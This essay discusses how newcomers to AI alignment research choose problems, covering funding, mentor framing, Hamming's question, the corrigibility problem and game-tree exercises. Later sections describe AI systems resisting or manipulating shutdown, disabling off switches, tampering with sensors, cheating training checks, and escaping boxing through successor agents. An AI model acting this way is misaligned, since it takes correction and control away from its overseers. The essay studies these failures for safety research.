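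One of them had several times spent months on the hard version of the problem, isolated and without funding, and had burned out each time. This person felt vindicated by the essay and believed that funders had failed people like them, but conceded that simple changes to funding would attract grifters. They wondered whether it would have helped to live in Berkeley, where many alignment researchers are, instead of Philadelphia. Although this person agrees with Wentworth, theirs is the clearest first-hand account of the harm that critics fear.

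Another respondent, who had quit alignment, also described burning out, but for the opposite reason. This person blamed a mindset of putting one's head down "to get something done", and said that funders had appealed desperately for talent and then wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. The junior researcher who saw value in one good paper had a similar experience. This researcher was much happier after giving up the habit of producing papers, and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress.

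These accounts suggest that short grants and isolation cause much of the harm, whichever problem people choose. Working on the hard part makes it worse, because a researcher can go much longer without producing anything a funder would recognize. If so, a mentor who sends a newcomer to work on the hard part without also finding them funding and colleagues leaves them with most of the risk.

A newcomer on an unusual line of theory may also be unable to replace a supervisor who leaves, whereas one working on debate or interpretability can find another. According to a theorist whom MIRI once supported, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people who had never worked there concluded that any research like MIRI's was doomed, and its extreme pessimism sapped the motivation of others. The theorist still thinks that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of that research.

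The harm of leaving early is easy to overstate. One reader, who identified with the STEM people from average universities, thought Alice's move to technical governance and Bob's incremental progress on debate were both good outcomes. Alice lost a few months and learned something true about the problem, while someone who spends five years on it and leaves exhausted loses much more.

Benson-Tilsen's advice is mostly about avoiding that second outcome. He says a researcher on the hard part will probably have to make some sacrifices, but that people often make unnecessary ones because they expect good work to hurt, when they could have been happier and more productive. He tells readers that they may not be cut out for this research, that this is fine, and that the guide is not for anyone mainly looking for a job. He also tells them to keep "lines of retreat", which for a newcomer might be a place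 in a doctoral program or some savings.

The field could reduce some of these drawbacks with little effort. Two readers suggested that people who work hard on a problem and get nowhere should publish an account of their attempt. Alice's months on ELK would then produce something a funder could read and the next person could use. Other readers wanted funders to back people rather than projects, as some startup investors do, and to accept research in which many small failures eventually lead to progress.

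### Who can get traction

Wentworth's critics get their strongest argument from his own view that making progress on the core problems takes roughly a physics postdoc's background. He means the level of skill rather than the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree. But he says a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not provide comparable general skill. He has tried training people without that skill and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

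If he is right, telling newcomers in general to work on the hard part is poor advice. He thinks the main route into alignment has been university clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He expects that most of their members, who are ordinary science and engineering students, won't see where to start on the hard part. In the invented example above, a student like this adds almost nothing to the chance of solving C, so even a small improvement to A is worth more. Tractable problems, governance and years of further study are better options for them.

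He replies that the field should recruit different people. In his experience, physicists tend to see where to start on the hard parts as soon as they understand them. He had in mind the crowd at the ILIAD conference, who he thought showed little sign of recoiling from the hard parts. Someone who sees where to start has less reason to turn away and is more likely to produce work that keeps funders interested.

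There is little evidence that physicists new to alignment can make progress on its core problems. People who travel to ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, have already decided that they can contribute, so we can't infer much about physicists in general from their confidence. One reader asked whether anybody had given the core problems to physics postdocs and checked whether they made progress or just stayed stuck for longer, and whether anything had come out of the conference six months later. The physics student who wrote to the forum had no research ideas, although it isn't clear that anyone had yet explained the hard parts to them. One of ILIAD's organizers was ambivalent about Wentworth using it as a model, and defended several kinds of mainstream work, including research on debate and demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior that might influence policy.

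Wentworth may also be wrong about who is entering the field. In response to the essay, the person who helps run MATS reported that only about 20 percent of fellows in the previous four programs or so were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. AI safety student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. These figures weaken his explanation of how the field reached its current state, but working professionals may still fall well short of his threshold.

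Others think he has picked the wrong skill. One reader argued that the hard parts call for independent judgment, creativity, an ability to move between detail and large structure, and above all a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before arriving at one of his theories. A skeptic replied that they had seen no promising work from people who had those qualities but were not also visibly very intelligent. Both based their views only on impressions.

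In the same discussion, Wentworth softened the claim. He said he had chosen physics postdocs mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, and people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools. He thinks people can learn most of that mathematics on their own, and that those who try and fail usually lack motivation. On this view, a newcomer could reach the threshold over several years, though not during a ten-week fellowship.

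It also changes what a mentor should say to a beginner. Someone who lacks the technical background could learn more mathematics and physics while earning a living from tractable work, and try the hard part for a limited period to see whether they find any footholds. Alice took a few months to learn that she had none. Trying again after more study would need funding that lasts longer than the usual grant. The person from MATS hoped to provide this for some fellows, so that they could explore for one or two years without a six-month deadline.

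## The objection that "the hard part" is the mentor's own framing

A newcomer with two years of funding and a strong background in mathematics still has to choose a problem, and usually relies on a mentor's judgment of where the difficulty lies. Critics object that the mentor also passes on a whole view of what future AI will be like, which the newcomer may adopt without noticing.

### What comes with the problem

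Suppose a mentor says the hard part is keeping a system's goals fixed while it becomes far more capable than its makers. Every plan has to solve this only if advanced systems will have goals in a fairly strong sense, their abilities will outgrow the developers' power to correct them, and the methods that keep today's models in line will stop working along the way. The mentor may have good reasons for believing all of this, but the mentee receives a problem, some reading and a first exercise, and may never see these assumptions written down. Once the mentee starts working on the problem, they rarely meet evidence about whether the assumptions are true.

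The objection applies even if the mentor is right. When mentees defer, they believe a claim because someone they trust believes it, without checking it themselves, so their agreement is not evidence for the claim. Suppose a claim about the hard part starts at even odds, and anyone who checks it independently reaches the right verdict 60 percent of the time. Each such person who agrees multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so ten of them bring the odds to about 58 to 1. Ten mentees who took the claim on trust would have agreed whether or not it was true, so the odds stay even. A funder would see ten capable people who share a view in both cases.

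One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thinks this happened to the theorists. The commenter says the early case for AI risk rested on rough analogies, especially with evolution, and on simplifications, such as an AI with unlimited computing power or with a strict boundary between its decisions and the outside world, and that research built on them was "a castle in the clouds" until people began experimenting on real models. Someone else replied that these are ordinary idealizations. The standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function also ignores limits on computing, and machine learning routinely assumes the same strict boundary, which theorists of agency had worked hard to remove. An idealization does little harm to someone who knows about it, so it matters a good deal whether the mentor points it out.

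### Thinking it through from scratch

Newcomers often already have a frame when they arrive. In *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the reviewer guesses that most people who work on AI safety do so because of Yudkowsky, in one way or another.

A research plan that one newcomer posted in 2023 shows how far such framing can reach. The newcomer, a computer science graduate, had followed advice to spend a day or so thinking about alignment from scratch, and arrived at two subproblems. One was steering a mind's thoughts at all, and the other was choosing values for it and getting them in, which is close to a claim about the hard part that researchers have since disputed. The plan compares the task to aiming a rocket at the moon, a comparison Yudkowsky had made popular, and proposes studying Wentworth's work on abstraction and MIRI's on agent foundations. The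 newcomer admitted that earlier reading, especially of Yudkowsky and Wentworth, had biased the result.

Perhaps a day of honest thought leads to those two subproblems because the two writers are right, but the newcomer had no way of telling. The plan also contains a claim that the research would still be useful if its picture of AI were wrong in important ways, for instance if a new kind of system replaced neural networks. It gives little argument for this, and anyone who believes the claim has much less reason to check whether the picture is right.

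People inherit optimistic frames too. Many in the field once thought of large language models as simulators that imitate whatever text they are continuing and have no goals of their own. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls concluding that developers could turn such a model into superhuman helpers with a little extra training and probably stay safe. He said so in a public talk to people learning about alignment. He now thinks he was wrong, misled by "ambient memes of the time" and by trying too hard to learn from the technology that was then doing best. A newcomer who chooses a mentor working on something tractable still faces this problem, because that mentor also has a view about which of today's results will carry over to stronger systems.

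### Carol's flinch

Wentworth offers a different explanation for why newcomers leave the hard part, and a mentor who adopts it may stop listening for disagreement. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth treats Carol's retreat from sensor tampering, the core of ELK, as a reflexive flinch that comes before any reason for it. The simplifying assumption is one of the reasons she finds afterwards, and he lists three others:

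- She says she isn't trying to solve the full problem, but the easier version should make useful progress.
- She says her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems.
- Most often, she doesn't think about whether the easier work helps. The people around her act as if it does, and that is enough.

Wentworth thinks that the reason she gives hardly matters, because she could always find another, and that the field has to deal with the flinch itself.

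When Carol relies on the people around her in this way, she is deferring to them. Deference would keep her working on the hard part equally well if those people shared Wentworth's view, as they would in the mostly separate community he wants for researchers on the core problems.

Some readers doubted that the flinch happens. One pointed out that researchers get credit for presenting new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another replied that it certainly happens, and that five years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and found that the vast majority were doing comfortable work, though this is little evidence of why they chose it. A blank wall may also have the opposite effect. A reader who teaches people how to think sometimes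 deliberately brings them up against one and tells them to think aloud. They go quiet, and the real mental work seems to start then.

### The puzzle-game workshop

Wentworth's only experimental support is the puzzle-game workshop run by Raemon, a LessWrong writer. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Raemon, 2024) describes one-to-one sessions with three fairly young alignment researchers. Each had to plan a level of *Baba Is You* in full and give a probability for each step.

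All three said that the level looked basically impossible unless some questionable assumption held, one they admitted they would not normally believe. They then gave that assumption about a 70 percent chance. When their plans failed, each researcher found a new doubtful assumption and again rated it at about 70 percent. Each made three such predictions, and all nine were wrong. Only one person ever lowered the estimate, to 60 percent.

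If those probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, nine misses in a row would happen about once in 38,000 tries. The attempts were not independent, because a person who misunderstands a level will probably keep misunderstanding it. Counting each person as a single trial at 70 percent still gives only about a 3 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) that all three would fail, so the overconfidence is probably real, though three people are a very small sample. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

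This supports what Wentworth says about simplifying assumptions. People who can't see a solution talk themselves into a convenient assumption, and the levels were solvable without it. But nobody in the sessions turned away from the hard problem to work on an easier one. They kept at it, planned badly, and found out they were wrong by playing the game, whereas Carol has no such way to find out with ELK.

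Raemon also drew a broader lesson from the exercise than Wentworth did. He warns both people who run experiments on current models and theorists who work on the hardest parts, since the theorists get weak feedback or none. He concludes that "we are guessing" about who has good taste in research for preventing catastrophe. A mentor's confidence about where the hard part lies could be the same kind of guess as the 70 percent in the exercise.

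Dmitry Vaintrob drew almost the opposite lesson from the discussion that followed. In *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), he argues that if people are this bad at solving a puzzle in one attempt, they should avoid situations that demand it. He thinks anyone who insists on a complete plan for AI safety now will overcommit to current ideas, which is also streetlighting. Raemon agreed that real plans won't run neatly from start to finish, but still wants researchers to have a clear story about how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts, and even that story depends on a view of which parts are hard.

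### Telling a flinch from a disagreement

Suppose Dana also leaves the core of ELK, but after a month's work on tampering, because she has concluded that a patchwork of imperfect checks would catch enough of it. When her mentor asks why, she says the easier version makes useful progress, which is one of the reasons on Carol's list. She has several arguments, so if he rebuts that one, she gives another. Wentworth expects exactly this from someone who is rationalizing. Her mentor can't tell her from Carol by her reasons, and if he believes the reasons don't matter, he has no cause to try.

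The same method can be used on anyone, including Wentworth. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize the ILIAD conference, answered *The Field of AI Alignment* with a parody about John, a physicist-turned-alignment researcher who needs to justify his own program's lack of empirical grounding. John can either engage carefully with other people's research or dismiss it provocatively, and he chooses to dismiss it because that doesn't require understanding it. The parody doesn't establish Wentworth's motives, as Oldenziel presumably knew, but it has the same form as the story about Carol and roughly as much evidence behind it.

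A later reviewer accused Wentworth of "armchair psychologizing" about the mental deficits that stop his opponents from agreeing with him, and said this was by far their least favorite kind of post on the site. The best reply is that Wentworth never offers the flinch as evidence that anyone is wrong. He says he takes the argument about streetlighting as settled elsewhere and is asking why so many people make the mistake. If they do make it, asking why is reasonable, and researchers who know about the flinch can watch for it in themselves.

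Another reader objected that Wentworth's view seemed to imply he could convince good researchers that their projects were doomed. The reader was fairly sure he couldn't, and thought it would be surprising if they all recoiled from a valid argument about every kind of useless work. Benson-Tilsen answered that one flinch can distort a person's view of many questions. For example, someone may be attached to the idea of confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. To protect that idea, they stop believing that an AI could become vastly more capable than people, and so they also miss the flaws in unrelated safety plans. This may well happen, but a mentor could also use it to explain any amount of disagreement, even when the disagreement is justified.

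Only someone who has already worked through the underlying arguments can give this reply, and a mentee hasn't. When a mentor tells a newcomer that they are flinching, the newcomer learns what the mentor has concluded about them but nothing new about sensor tampering. A fairer test would be to ask Carol, before any argument starts, which finding would send her back to the core of ELK. If someone then produced that finding and she gave a new reason not to go back, the charge of flinching would have some support. The mentor could likewise say which finding would make the core of ELK the wrong place to work.

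### Finding out where one already defers

Benson-Tilsen, who himself advocates working on the hard part, gives the most detailed advice on this. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions. He considers this normal and necessary, but thinks it will probably stop them from contributing much. He advises them to work out where they defer, then start to doubt and investigate those points themselves. He worries most about background questions that steer everything else a person investigates. People often leave these unexamined for years, and by then their research life depends on the answers.

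He also warns against a shortcut he calls the "Outside the Box" Box. A newcomer who has heard that they should question assumptions asks what alignment even is, or what AI should be aligned to. He agrees that nobody has satisfactory answers. But he thinks people often ask these questions because those assumptions are the easiest to challenge, and use the questions to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach. This accusation has the same weakness as the flinch, since a mentor could make it about any awkward question. It is easier to check, though, because the mentor can first ask the newcomer to restate the lesson.

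He advises mentors to give very motivated mentees firm guidance that is as abstract as possible, like a climbing coach who suggests trying a wider variety of moves rather than saying where to put a foot. He also advises against telling a mentee to rely on a particular person about a key question, because the mentee will learn to defer to somebody, which is probably the wrong lesson. This approach leaves mentees room to find their own way of thinking but gives them little concrete direction, and he suggests it only for active people.

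His reading list fits poorly with this. He recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and suggests not reading much more, because he thinks nobody can get the necessary understanding from books. A newcomer who followed this advice literally would read one author's account of the difficulty and few others. Raemon instead wants researchers to learn from mentors with different views, write down their basic assumptions, and ask what they would do if the central ones were false. Raemon admits to having no proof yet that this kind of training helps.

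Benson-Tilsen has no proof either. He has suggested that roughly ten people take some job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them, except perhaps for some who ended up at MIRI, himself included. He guesses that most people adopt the opinions of their workplace and lose the motivation or the time to think for themselves.

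### Asking MATS to teach it

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, proposed a more formal remedy, which was to hold many more seminars on scientific method and research strategy. The previous cohort's seminars had barely covered these subjects. The letter argued that alignment theorists need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science because the field has no settled methods and independent researchers lack the regular experiments that AI companies can run. Universities leave students to absorb this from their supervisors. The writer doubted that method even at universities, because it depends so much on the supervisor, and thought it would work worse in a program that lasts months instead of years.

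One of the people who run MATS replied in the comments that the program already taught breadth, depth and originality. The originality part included identifying specific ways AI could go badly wrong and working backward from them to research. MATS had also run several workshops on research strategy in the winter of 2022–23, and fellows could talk regularly to support staff in "airgapped" sessions, which presumably meant that nothing they said would reach their mentors. The letter's writer conceded that MATS was already doing most of what the letter asked, although outsiders couldn't see it.

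The sessions with support staff come closest to answering the objection, because they let a fellow question the mentor's framing with someone who didn't supply it. But mentors had the final say over which projects they offered, and the general curriculum was optional, so a fellow could question the framing in a session and still spend the rest of the program working within it.

The letter also showed that a course in questioning assumptions brings its own assumptions. Its writer proposed talks on ethical naturalism, the view that moral questions can be studied scientifically. MATS did not think this broadly useful but was open to hosting a seminar. The writer's views on which kinds of technical research were worthwhile were just as contestable, and another commenter objected to several of them.

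### Checking one claim

A newcomer can do some of this alone by asking four questions about any claim that something is the hard part:

1. What does it assume about future AI?
2. What would refute it?
3. Who disputes it, and on what grounds?
4. What does it predict about current systems?

The claim behind Carol's story, as a mentor might put it, is that any successful plan must work without accurate feedback from the sensors people use to check the system.

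This assumes that the system will be able to change what the sensors show, or at least tell when something else has changed it. It also assumes that training will reward whatever looks good on the sensors, so the system can gain from a false picture. Least obviously, it assumes that no independent check will survive. If developers could read the system's knowledge from its internal workings, or see the damage in time to correct it, they could tolerate some bad sensors.

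A refutation would need at least one check that keeps working when the sensors fail. Researchers could build test cases in which they know the truth but the sensors don't show it, train a model only on cases where the sensors are accurate, and see whether it reports the truth in the test cases. Success would count against the claim for models about as capable as the one tested. But Wentworth says that tampering makes problems undetectable in extreme cases, so a defender can always reply that the tested model was not extreme enough. A proof that some kind of sensor can't be fooled would answer this, but no such proof is known.

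A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* calls its pessimism about ELK and debate massively overconfident. Theoretical objections can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but the commenter thinks nobody has done that here, and that the worst-case arguments leave room for a patchwork of partial solutions. The commenter suspects that people often declare trial and error a failure because they stopped at the first apparent obstacle. This reverses Carol's story, because here the pessimist is the one who gives up too early.

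The claim predicts that current models under strong training pressure will learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. There is evidence for this. A reader of *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* listed two related findings. One is that training a model where it can cheat makes it behave badly more generally, unless the developers present cheating as acceptable. The other is that training on a model's outputs can make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. But people who favor a patchwork of checks also expect these results, and plan to add more checks.

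The two sides disagree about how well the added checks will work. The mentor's claim gains support if each more capable model evades a larger share of them, and loses some if new checks that take little effort to add keep that share steady. Before starting work, the newcomer can ask the mentor how capable a model would have to be for a steady share to count as evidence against the claim.

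## Hamming's question and the condition he attached to it

A newcomer who still believes a claim about the hard part after questioning it must then decide whether to work on that part. Wentworth tells researchers to tackle the Hamming problems. Richard Hamming urged scientists to work on important problems, but he counted a problem as important only if the researcher had a plausible way to begin on it.

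### At the chemistry table

In his talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) described how he started eating lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs, where he worked for thirty years. He asked them what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time after that, he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and he then had to find other people to eat with.

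In the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming that the question had bothered him all summer, though he hadn't changed his research. McCall soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard the other chemists' names mentioned in science again, and he thought they had failed because they couldn't ask themselves the question. McCall's story is a reason to ask the question, but it gives little guidance on whether to drop one's current project, and he may have been promoted for other reasons.

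Hamming then warned that what makes a problem important is "that you have a reasonable attack", whatever the consequences of solving it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each guarantee a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, but he did not count them as important problems because they had no such attack, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there.

By this definition, a problem's importance depends on who is working on it and when. A physicist who recognizes the mathematics in a problem may have an attack on it that a recent graduate lacks, and antigravity could become important if someone found a way to attack it.

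Hamming didn't stick to the definition, however. He also said that most great scientists know 10 to 20 important problems for which they are still "looking for an attack", which by his definition are not important yet. He probably meant that scientists should keep these problems in mind while working on other things, since he then described them dropping everything else when a new idea bears on one. He spent Friday afternoons, 10 percent of his time, on large questions about his field. A fellow on a ten-week program who did the same would spend five working days on such questions.

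Other parts of the talk support starting small. Hamming thought fame ruined some scientists, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, because they would no longer plant "the little acorns" from which large results grow. He was talking about people who had already succeeded, but a newcomer who goes straight for the hard part also skips the small problems. One reason he gave for talented people failing is that they don't turn a difficult problem into an easier one that is still important. By that standard, Wentworth's Carol did nothing wrong in making her problem easier, provided the easier problem still matters.

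### How the question reached alignment researchers

The question reached the alignment community partly through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. *The Hamming Question* (Raemon, 2019) reproduces AI safety researcher Vika Krakovna's account of a weekend workshop for past attendees. Twelve of them asked themselves and each other what the most important problems in their lives were, and what was stopping them from working on those problems.

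CFAR later published its prompts for the exercise in *Appendix: Hamming Questions* (CFAR!Duncan, 2022), which describes them as preparation for a discussion. Groups of four or five people spent 20 to 30 minutes on each person's problem. According to *Appendix: How to run a successful Hamming circle* (2022), participants brought problems such as finding a spouse, raising $250,000 for a startup, and whether they could have a meaningful effect on existential risk. In one prompt, people look for good outcomes that they don't think about because these seem too big or "too impossible". This comes close to reversing Hamming's condition. It may be good advice for people who give up too easily on their own lives, but it wouldn't stop a scientist from spending ten years on antigravity.

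Some readers of Raemon's post noticed that the question had changed. One thought it belonged in science, where a neglected problem can usually wait until somebody returns to it. That is less true of alignment, where many researchers expect to run out of time. Another thought alignment failed Hamming's test, because nobody had a reasonable attack on it when people started working on it, and nobody had one yet. This reader thought the stakes were so high that people had to try anyway, with whatever attack was relatively reasonable.

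Wentworth brought the question back to research in March 2022 with *Research Hamming Questions*. He tells readers to set a timer for at least two minutes and write down the most important problems in their field. He then has them ask what the field would have achieved if it were perfect, what nobody can measure yet, and which concept seems central but still lacks the right formulation, as causality did before the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. He also asks where the field has "pica", after the condition in which people who lack iron crave ice. Researchers in a field with pica pursue things that look as though they will help with its main problems but won't, which is close to streetlighting.

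The post ends with Hamming's two follow-up questions, but Wentworth leaves out the condition about a reasonable attack. A commenter supplied it and suggested that alignment as a whole was the important problem, while agent foundations and similar programs were the attacks. The commenter added that if those attacks aren't reasonable, Hamming would not have considered alignment important. Someone replied that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite fit a field that hasn't settled on its basic concepts.

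At the end of 2022, Wentworth used the post in his training for MATS participants. They spent five minutes on each set of questions and used their answers to plan projects the next day. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, written by a participant, calls the questions very useful but says the answers didn't lead to a good plan, because the participant didn't know how to divide their time between learning skills and doing research. Hamming's condition would have helped here, because someone who has no attack on any of the problems they have listed has a good reason to keep learning.

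### Between solvable and hopeless

Wentworth's rule in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* is that a problem that looks fairly solvable probably isn't a hard part. A newcomer who follows both Wentworth and Hamming has to avoid those problems as well as the ones nobody can begin on.

A problem can satisfy both Hamming's condition and Wentworth's rule if a researcher knows how to begin on it but not how to finish, as Wentworth does with natural latents. A newcomer, who knows fewer techniques, may find very few such problems. Which problems qualify also changes as the field learns more. When somebody finds a way into a problem, it starts to meet Hamming's condition, but it also begins to look more solvable, so a mentor who applies Wentworth's rule mechanically would start sending people elsewhere.

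Often the newcomer will find no way to attack the problem. They could then leave it alone, work on finding an attack, or try to prove that the problem is impossible. Researchers have tried versions of all three on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. One reader answered Wentworth's questions in a comment and wrote "corrigibility" three times for the one about central concepts that nobody can formulate.

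### The problem from 2015

The term comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, for an agent with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists what they wanted from the agent:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't prevent anyone from pressing the button.
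- It doesn't cause anyone to press it.
- Any new agents that it creates are corrigible too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary task.

Each requirement is simple, but they are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down. It gains by blocking the shutdown button. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 12, it gains by getting somebody to press the button. If they set both scores to 10, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into an agent it creates. Soares and his co-authors found no utility function that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

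### Leaving it until an idea turns up

A newcomer who took Hamming's definition literally would have put corrigibility on a list in 2015 and worked on something else. Today they could study how existing models respond to shutdown without first solving the theoretical problem. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report that unfinished tasks lead some leading language models to resist shutdown, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test.

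This work gives quick feedback and could show that the problem is urgent. It doesn't show which utility function to use, although a surprising result might suggest one. The greater weakness is that Hamming assumed somebody would come up with the new idea. If newcomers are advised to leave corrigibility on a list, only the few who ignore the advice are likely to find a way to approach the problem.

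### Making the search for an attack the work

The person who thought Hamming's scheme didn't fit alignment also described a way to look for attacks by picking a problem that would be easy if one understood what was going on, then trying to solve it. The shutdown button suits this method well because it seems like it should be easy. Researchers who have made progress on it have usually changed the problem until they could start.

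Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an agent wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the agent is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the human. If it acts regardless, the expected value is 0. If it lets the human switch it off, the human will do so only when the action is bad, so the expected value is 5. The agent therefore accepts shutdown, but only because the researchers assumed that it already shares the human's goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls satisfying that assumption a difficult open problem in its own right.

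Others changed different parts of the problem. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong looked for a corrigible way of behaving instead of a corrigible scoring rule, but had to leave the agent itself and the shutdown signal out of the agent's model of the world. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the problem to two requirements, that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and that it tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

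These researchers said what they had changed, so others could see which part of the problem was missing and try to put it back. *Corrigibility Transformation*, for instance, offers a method that can be applied to any goal and still works when the agent knows the method exists. A skeptical mentor could still call each of these changes a flinch, since each made the problem easier to start on. A newcomer who makes a similar change can protect themselves by writing down which requirement they dropped and what it would take to restore it.

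### Trying to prove it impossible

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, was the reader of Wentworth's *Principles* who suggested trying to prove a hard part impossible. He also mentioned a result in theoretical computer science about whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The result shows that no proof that treats algorithms as black boxes can settle the question, which saves other people from trying such proofs.

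Hamming similarly said that many scientists who couldn't solve a problem began to study why not, and got an important result that way. A proof has the further advantage that other people can check it, so a newcomer would have something to show a funder.

Ten years after *Corrigibility*, Aran Nayebi proved an impossibility result of this kind in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). It shows that no single, unrestricted reward can guarantee everything the 2015 paper asked for. Intuitively, a single reward lets an agent trade safety for performance. If it loses 1,000 points for disabling its off switch but gains 2,000 on its task by doing so, it will disable the switch. A larger penalty only raises the gain needed to make that worthwhile. The reader who wrote "corrigibility" three times had already argued that corrigibility was often impossible for agents that maximize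 reward.

The proof also suggested a way around the obstacle. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The score for each goal has a limit, and the gaps between priorities are so large that no success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher goal.

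Nayebi describes the results as the first rigorous guarantees of corrigibility, both for a single decision and over many steps, even when the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. But Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already described a safety layer for very advanced agents and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which contain no forces strong enough to break it. The off-switch game also came with a proof. Nayebi's claim to be first is more plausible if limited to the 2015 requirements, over many steps and with incomplete information.

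The guarantee also assumes that the four safety goals look only one step ahead. An agent with strictly ordered goals considers a lower goal only when its options tie on the higher ones, and long-range predictions almost never tie exactly. Several actions can tie on a one-step test, such as whether the agent waited for approval, and the agent can then choose among them by how well they do the task. Nayebi allows for some error in learning and planning, and shows that the chance of failure then grows linearly instead of exponentially. But the theorem applies to an agent that pursues these five goals at least approximately, and it does not show how to train one. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a system that someone may have tampered with will remain safe forever, although auditors can check its behavior over a limited period.

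Designers would therefore still have to solve inner alignment. Someone with a machine learning background now has a reasonable place to begin, because Nayebi leaves open whether current models trained this way would fail rarely enough to be acceptable. A theorist who believes inner alignment is the hard part will find no attack on it here and faces the same three choices again.

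## Can the judgment be taught? Propose-and-break exercises

Deciding whether to leave a problem alone, look for an attack on it or try to prove it impossible requires judging where the difficulty lies. Newcomers who can't yet do this have to rely on a mentor's judgment. Some mentors try to teach the skill with an exercise in which one person proposes an alignment plan, another finds how it fails, and the first patches it. If the exercise works, newcomers can find a hard part themselves and rely less on their mentors.

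### Building the tree

Wentworth calls his version the game tree of alignment. A game tree in chess shows the moves a player could make, the replies to each, and the answers to those replies. In his version, humanity moves by proposing a plan, and nature replies with a way for it to go wrong. Two or three people share a document and work through these steps:

1. One person lists as many alignment proposals as they can, without much detail.
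2. The others write under each proposal how it would fail.
3. The proposer adds a patch below each failure.
4. The others break the patch, and the exchange continues for as long as anyone has something to add.
5. When the tree becomes too big to manage, everyone looks for failures that turn up on many branches.

The failures that recur are the taut constraints. A constraint is taut if it stops you from doing better and slack if it doesn't. Someone who fills a suitcase with pillows runs out of space long before they reach the airline's weight limit, so space is taut and weight is slack. Wentworth uses the exercise because he thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends and problems of little value. He hopes the tree will lead them to the important problems sooner.

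One group of participants left a record of its tree, *Alignment Game Tree*, which contains seven proposals. One of the fullest branches starts from an AI with a narrow task and a time limit. In plainer words, it runs like this:

- Proposal: Give the AI five minutes and few resources, so that it can't do much harm.
  - Break: It hands the work to another five-minute agent, which does the same, and so on. Or it hands the work to an agent with no limits.
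    - Patch A: Put the same limits on any successor, or forbid the AI to create one.
      - Break: Somebody has to define "successor" rigorously.
    - Patch B: Box the AI in, so that it really has only the computing power it was allotted.
      - Break: It leaves behind a program that somebody runs later.
        - Patch: A person checks everything it produces.
          - Break: The person can't tell what a program written by a more capable system is for.
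    - Patch C: Build an AI that truly values finishing in five minutes, so that using a helper counts as a worse result.
      - Break: Defining that value rigorously is as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

The group left patch B unanswered, and the three lines below it are an illustration of how the branch might continue.

The patches look different, but they all require a way to find out what a system is trying to do, in terms the designers understand, and the designers don't have one. To define a successor, they must decide whether to count a script that runs overnight or a person the AI has persuaded to help. The natural definition is anything that carries on the AI's aims, but applying it requires knowing those aims. The person checking the boxed AI's program needs to know what it is for, and patch C requires an AI with one particular aim. The timer doesn't provide a way to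 find out a system's aims, so the need for one is a candidate for a taut constraint.

The rest of the group's tree fits this reading fairly well. For four of the other six proposals, critics asked in some form how anyone would know that the system had the right goals. One of the four was to build an AI whose behavior comes from many learned habits, including human values. The critics asked how anyone would know that those values had formed and would win out over the other habits. A fifth proposal, to penalize the AI for using energy or effort, stopped at the question of how to define the penalty. The sixth was to map a network's goals from the inside and discard any network with bad ones. It addresses the recurring question most directly, and nobody wrote an objection to it. But when the group discussed the next proposal on the list, they asked what would happen if people couldn't interpret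 the goals, and that question applies here too.

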